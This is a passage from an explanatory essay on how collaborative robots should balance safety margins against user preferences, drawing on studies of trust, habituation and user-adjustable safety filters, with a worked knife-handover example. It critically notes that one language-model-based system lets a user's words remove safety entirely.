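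When the advisers started from typical weights, adapting brought no benefit and made students less willing to rely on the adviser than on the one that never learned, a statistically significant difference. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive adviser seem less predictable. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) similarly warns that robots' adaptive, unpredictable movements may reduce trust, and also safety if errors occur. A person who has learned the path of a robot arm carrying a knife may not want that path to change, even if the change is meant to help them.

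The two experiments involved different students, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, the fixed adviser with typical weights earned more trust than the adaptive one that started from nothing (0.73 compared with 0.65). A company might therefore gain more from choosing a sensible default than from learning each worker's λ. These students were all young and most cared more about health than time, so a sensible default would be harder to choose for a more varied workforce.

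The evidence for adapting is also weaker for robot arms than for advisers. This adviser never moved near anyone, the health at stake was a game character's, and students could refuse any advice.

### How people get used to a robot arm

Someone who works beside a robot arm every day may also change their mind about it. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) followed 40 students through their first 12 rounds of work with a robot arm, about 20 minutes in total. The students screwed nuts onto bolts while the arm removed blocks from the same table. After each round, they rated their comfort from 0 to 10.

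The researchers varied the arm's speed, how easily the student could guess its target from its motion, and how far its workspace overlapped with the student's. Students who shared more space with the arm felt less comfortable, and their comfort varied more from round to round. Neither speed nor the ease of guessing the target made a significant difference to comfort, although even the faster arm averaged only 0.19 m/s, well below the 0.50 m/s of the arm with the knife.

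Students also stopped to wait for the arm less often as they gained experience, and reported little discomfort by the end. This is good for fluency, but it doesn't show how dangerous the arm is, because the arm never failed or changed its behaviour. People will naturally relax after 12 harmless rounds, even if the robot is unsafe and an accident just hasn't happened yet.

People can feel less safe with a robot as they become more familiar with it. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) had a mobile robot evacuate pretend casualties along an 11-metre route. Of the 61 participants, 31 rode on the robot and 30 stood by as it passed, and each went through six trips. The researchers had expected everyone to feel safer with repetition, but the riders came to feel less safe. Physical contact and a lack of control may make repeated rides more unsettling than repeated watching.

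Any preference the robot learns may therefore be out of date within an hour. Someone running out of time, for example, may become more willing to take risks. The Michigan algorithm assumed that preferences stay the same, but in the University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, Bhat says the team wants to remove this assumption.

### Filters that follow the user's idea of safety

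Prabhakar and Billard (2022) propose in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* that robots should learn what each user considers safe, separately from how the user likes a task done. They compare this to driving, where some people want a gentle ride and others find one annoying. They argue that a robot will put off cautious users if it seems reckless and other users if it seems timid.

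In this scheme, a user watches or demonstrates motions, such as a robot tossing them an object slowly or quickly, and labels each one safe, risky or unsafe. The robot learns a safety filter from the labels. As the user gains confidence, they can relabel the motions. To save them time, the robot asks only about those near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Prabhakar and Billard would use this filter alongside the ordinary filter that prevents injuries. If a motion has to pass both, the user's labels can only make the robot more careful than the ordinary filter requires. Relabelling a motion as safe removes the user's own restriction but not the ordinary filter's. The arrangement is sensible, but it comes from a short position paper with no experiment.

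In *GPTAlly*, Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a system that adjusts to how safe users say they feel. If a user says they are not confident around robots, for example, the language model GPT-4 turns this into a factor between 0 and 2. The system multiplies this factor by a danger score calculated from the robot arm's speed and its distance from the person. The arm stops when the result exceeds 0.8, so a higher factor makes it stop further away.

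The researchers gave 12 such statements to GPT-4 and, through an online form, to 32 people. GPT-4's factors varied across the statements in much the same way as the people's. GPT-4 also chose a higher factor for someone who said they were heartbroken, though it is not obvious that heartbreak should change how a robot measures danger.

The participants then watched an arm with a factor of 0.5 or 1.5 and rated how satisfied they were compared with a neutral robot. The median ratings were similar. Bastin and colleagues state that at least 75 percent of ratings were above neutral, but their figure, a 75th percentile above 3, shows only that about a quarter were. None of the participants stood beside the arm, so the ratings are weak evidence of how safe it would have felt.

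In a separate test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a stopped arm should wait, back away or choose another object. It chose correctly about 80 percent of the time on average, but less than half the time under a few instructions. Bastin and colleagues recommend the system mainly for situations where mistakes do little harm.

The lowest setting on the scale is more worrying than the average accuracy. The project's page, *Safety Evaluation*, describes a factor of 0 as "removing safety entirely". At that setting, distance and speed don't affect the danger score until the arm touches the person. A separate module keeps the arm inside its workspace and rejects target positions in the user's direction, but it sets the arm's speed from the same score that the user's words have already changed. An overconfident worker could therefore say something that keeps the robot from slowing down.

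### Should users be able to relax the margin?

The simplest argument for letting people who work with a robot set the balance is that their own faces are at risk. People often take risks for convenience, and a surgical nurse who handles blades every day may reasonably find a 0.60 m detour absurd. The argument works best when the same person gets both the benefit and the harm. The University of Michigan gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's pain against the speed of their recovery. The patient experiences both, so the patient seems the right person to choose.

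Care work adds a practical reason, since a robot that must keep its distance cannot dress, wash or feed anyone. Closeness can also be part of the help. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people who walk closer to the humanoid robot guiding them trust it more. Too much caution can stop a useful task. In GPTAlly's hardest demonstration, the robot arm had to place a cube in the user's hand, and a high danger score could prevent it from finishing.

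Getting someone's weights wrong also reduces their trust in the robot. In a study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), robots that misread their partner's attitude to risk seemed less trustworthy than those that read it correctly, and trust in them declined over time.

On a factory floor, though, the company gains the ten minutes a shift that the direct path saves, while the worker suffers any cut it causes. Even if workers can choose the path, a manager can set a production target that only the direct path will meet, and everyone will then appear to prefer it. The robot would learn a low λ from these choices, which would be mistaken for the workers' values. The review of personalisation notes that research on adaptive robots has rarely addressed such ethical questions. It cites guidance on stress that favours machines that do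 not impose a rate of work.

Habituation weakens the case for letting workers set the balance, even when nobody pressures them, because a worker learns almost nothing from hundreds of smooth handovers about the rare one in which the worker leans forward.

A safety margin also protects people who did not choose it. If a worker lets the arm swing faster, the colleague at the next bench is also put at risk. A child who wanders up to a robot in a kitchen cannot consent to the risk, moves unpredictably, and has a face at about table height. In a shared space, the robot should therefore use the largest margin that anyone within reach needs, even if the person instructing it prefers a smaller one.

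### A fixed limit with room to adjust inside it

An obvious compromise is to let users adjust the robot's behaviour only within limits they cannot change. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for modular safeguards and distinguish physical limits from human-centred safety. With separate modules, an engineer could adjust the robot's style of behaviour without changing the physical limits. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its motion planning already protects the person, and the system adds styles of behaviour that differ in speed, distance and smoothness.

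In the handover, requiring the blade to stay at least 0.30 m from the face rules out the direct path. That leaves the detour and the compromise path, which takes 2.8 seconds and passes at 0.325 m. A person with λ = 2 gets the compromise and a person with λ = 6 gets the detour. However much weight the production engineer puts on time, the blade comes no closer than 0.325 m.

A limit on distance alone is not enough, because a faster blade needs more room. The safety score that Pandey and colleagues used suggests a way to adjust speed as well. In simplified form, it is:

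score = ((distance − minimum distance) ÷ (comfortable distance − minimum distance))^ρ

The exponent ρ (rho) differs from person to person. A higher ρ gives a more cautious score, but the score is zero at the minimum distance whatever the value of ρ. The study calculated each person's ρ afterwards and did not use it to control the robot. It also found that people fell into a small number of types, so a robot might need only a few settings.

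Suppose the arm with the knife multiplies its normal speed of 0.50 m/s by this score, using the earlier boundaries of 0.32 m and 0.74 m. The last row gives the fastest speed that the separation formula allows at each distance, and the last column assumes that the blade stays 0.60 m from the face throughout:

| Setting | Speed at 0.74 m | At 0.60 m | At 0.45 m | At 0.32 m | Time for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
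| Cautious (ρ = 2) | 0.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0 | 7.2 s |
| Neutral (ρ = 1) | 0.50 m/s | 0.33 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0 | 4.8 s |
| Bold (ρ = 0.5) | 0.50 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0 | 3.9 s |
| Separation limit | 0.50 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0 | 4.6 s |

All three settings stop the arm at 0.32 m, but everywhere between the two boundaries the bold setting moves the arm too fast to stop in time if the person moves towards it. The fixed limit therefore has to cover every combination of speed and distance, and a separate check has to override the user's setting when it breaks that limit.

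With that check in place, the boldest user can save only about 0.2 seconds compared with the neutral setting, while a cautious user can slow the arm as much as they like. The separation limit would also make the arm move very slowly at the closest point of the compromise path, which a risk-tolerant user may find frustrating.

The compromise also leaves open who sets the outer limit, and choosing that limit is as much a value judgement as choosing λ. A limit of 0.10 m would let the user decide whether the robot takes the direct path, while a limit of 0.60 m would leave them almost no choice. Whoever sets the limit needs a different one for each kind of object the robot might hold.

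A fixed limit does not remove pressure from an employer either. A worker who chooses the cautious setting adds 2.4 seconds to each handover compared with the neutral one, or 20 minutes over a shift of 500 handovers, which a manager will notice. Unless the production target allows for those 20 minutes, the worker cannot use the cautious setting and still meet the target.
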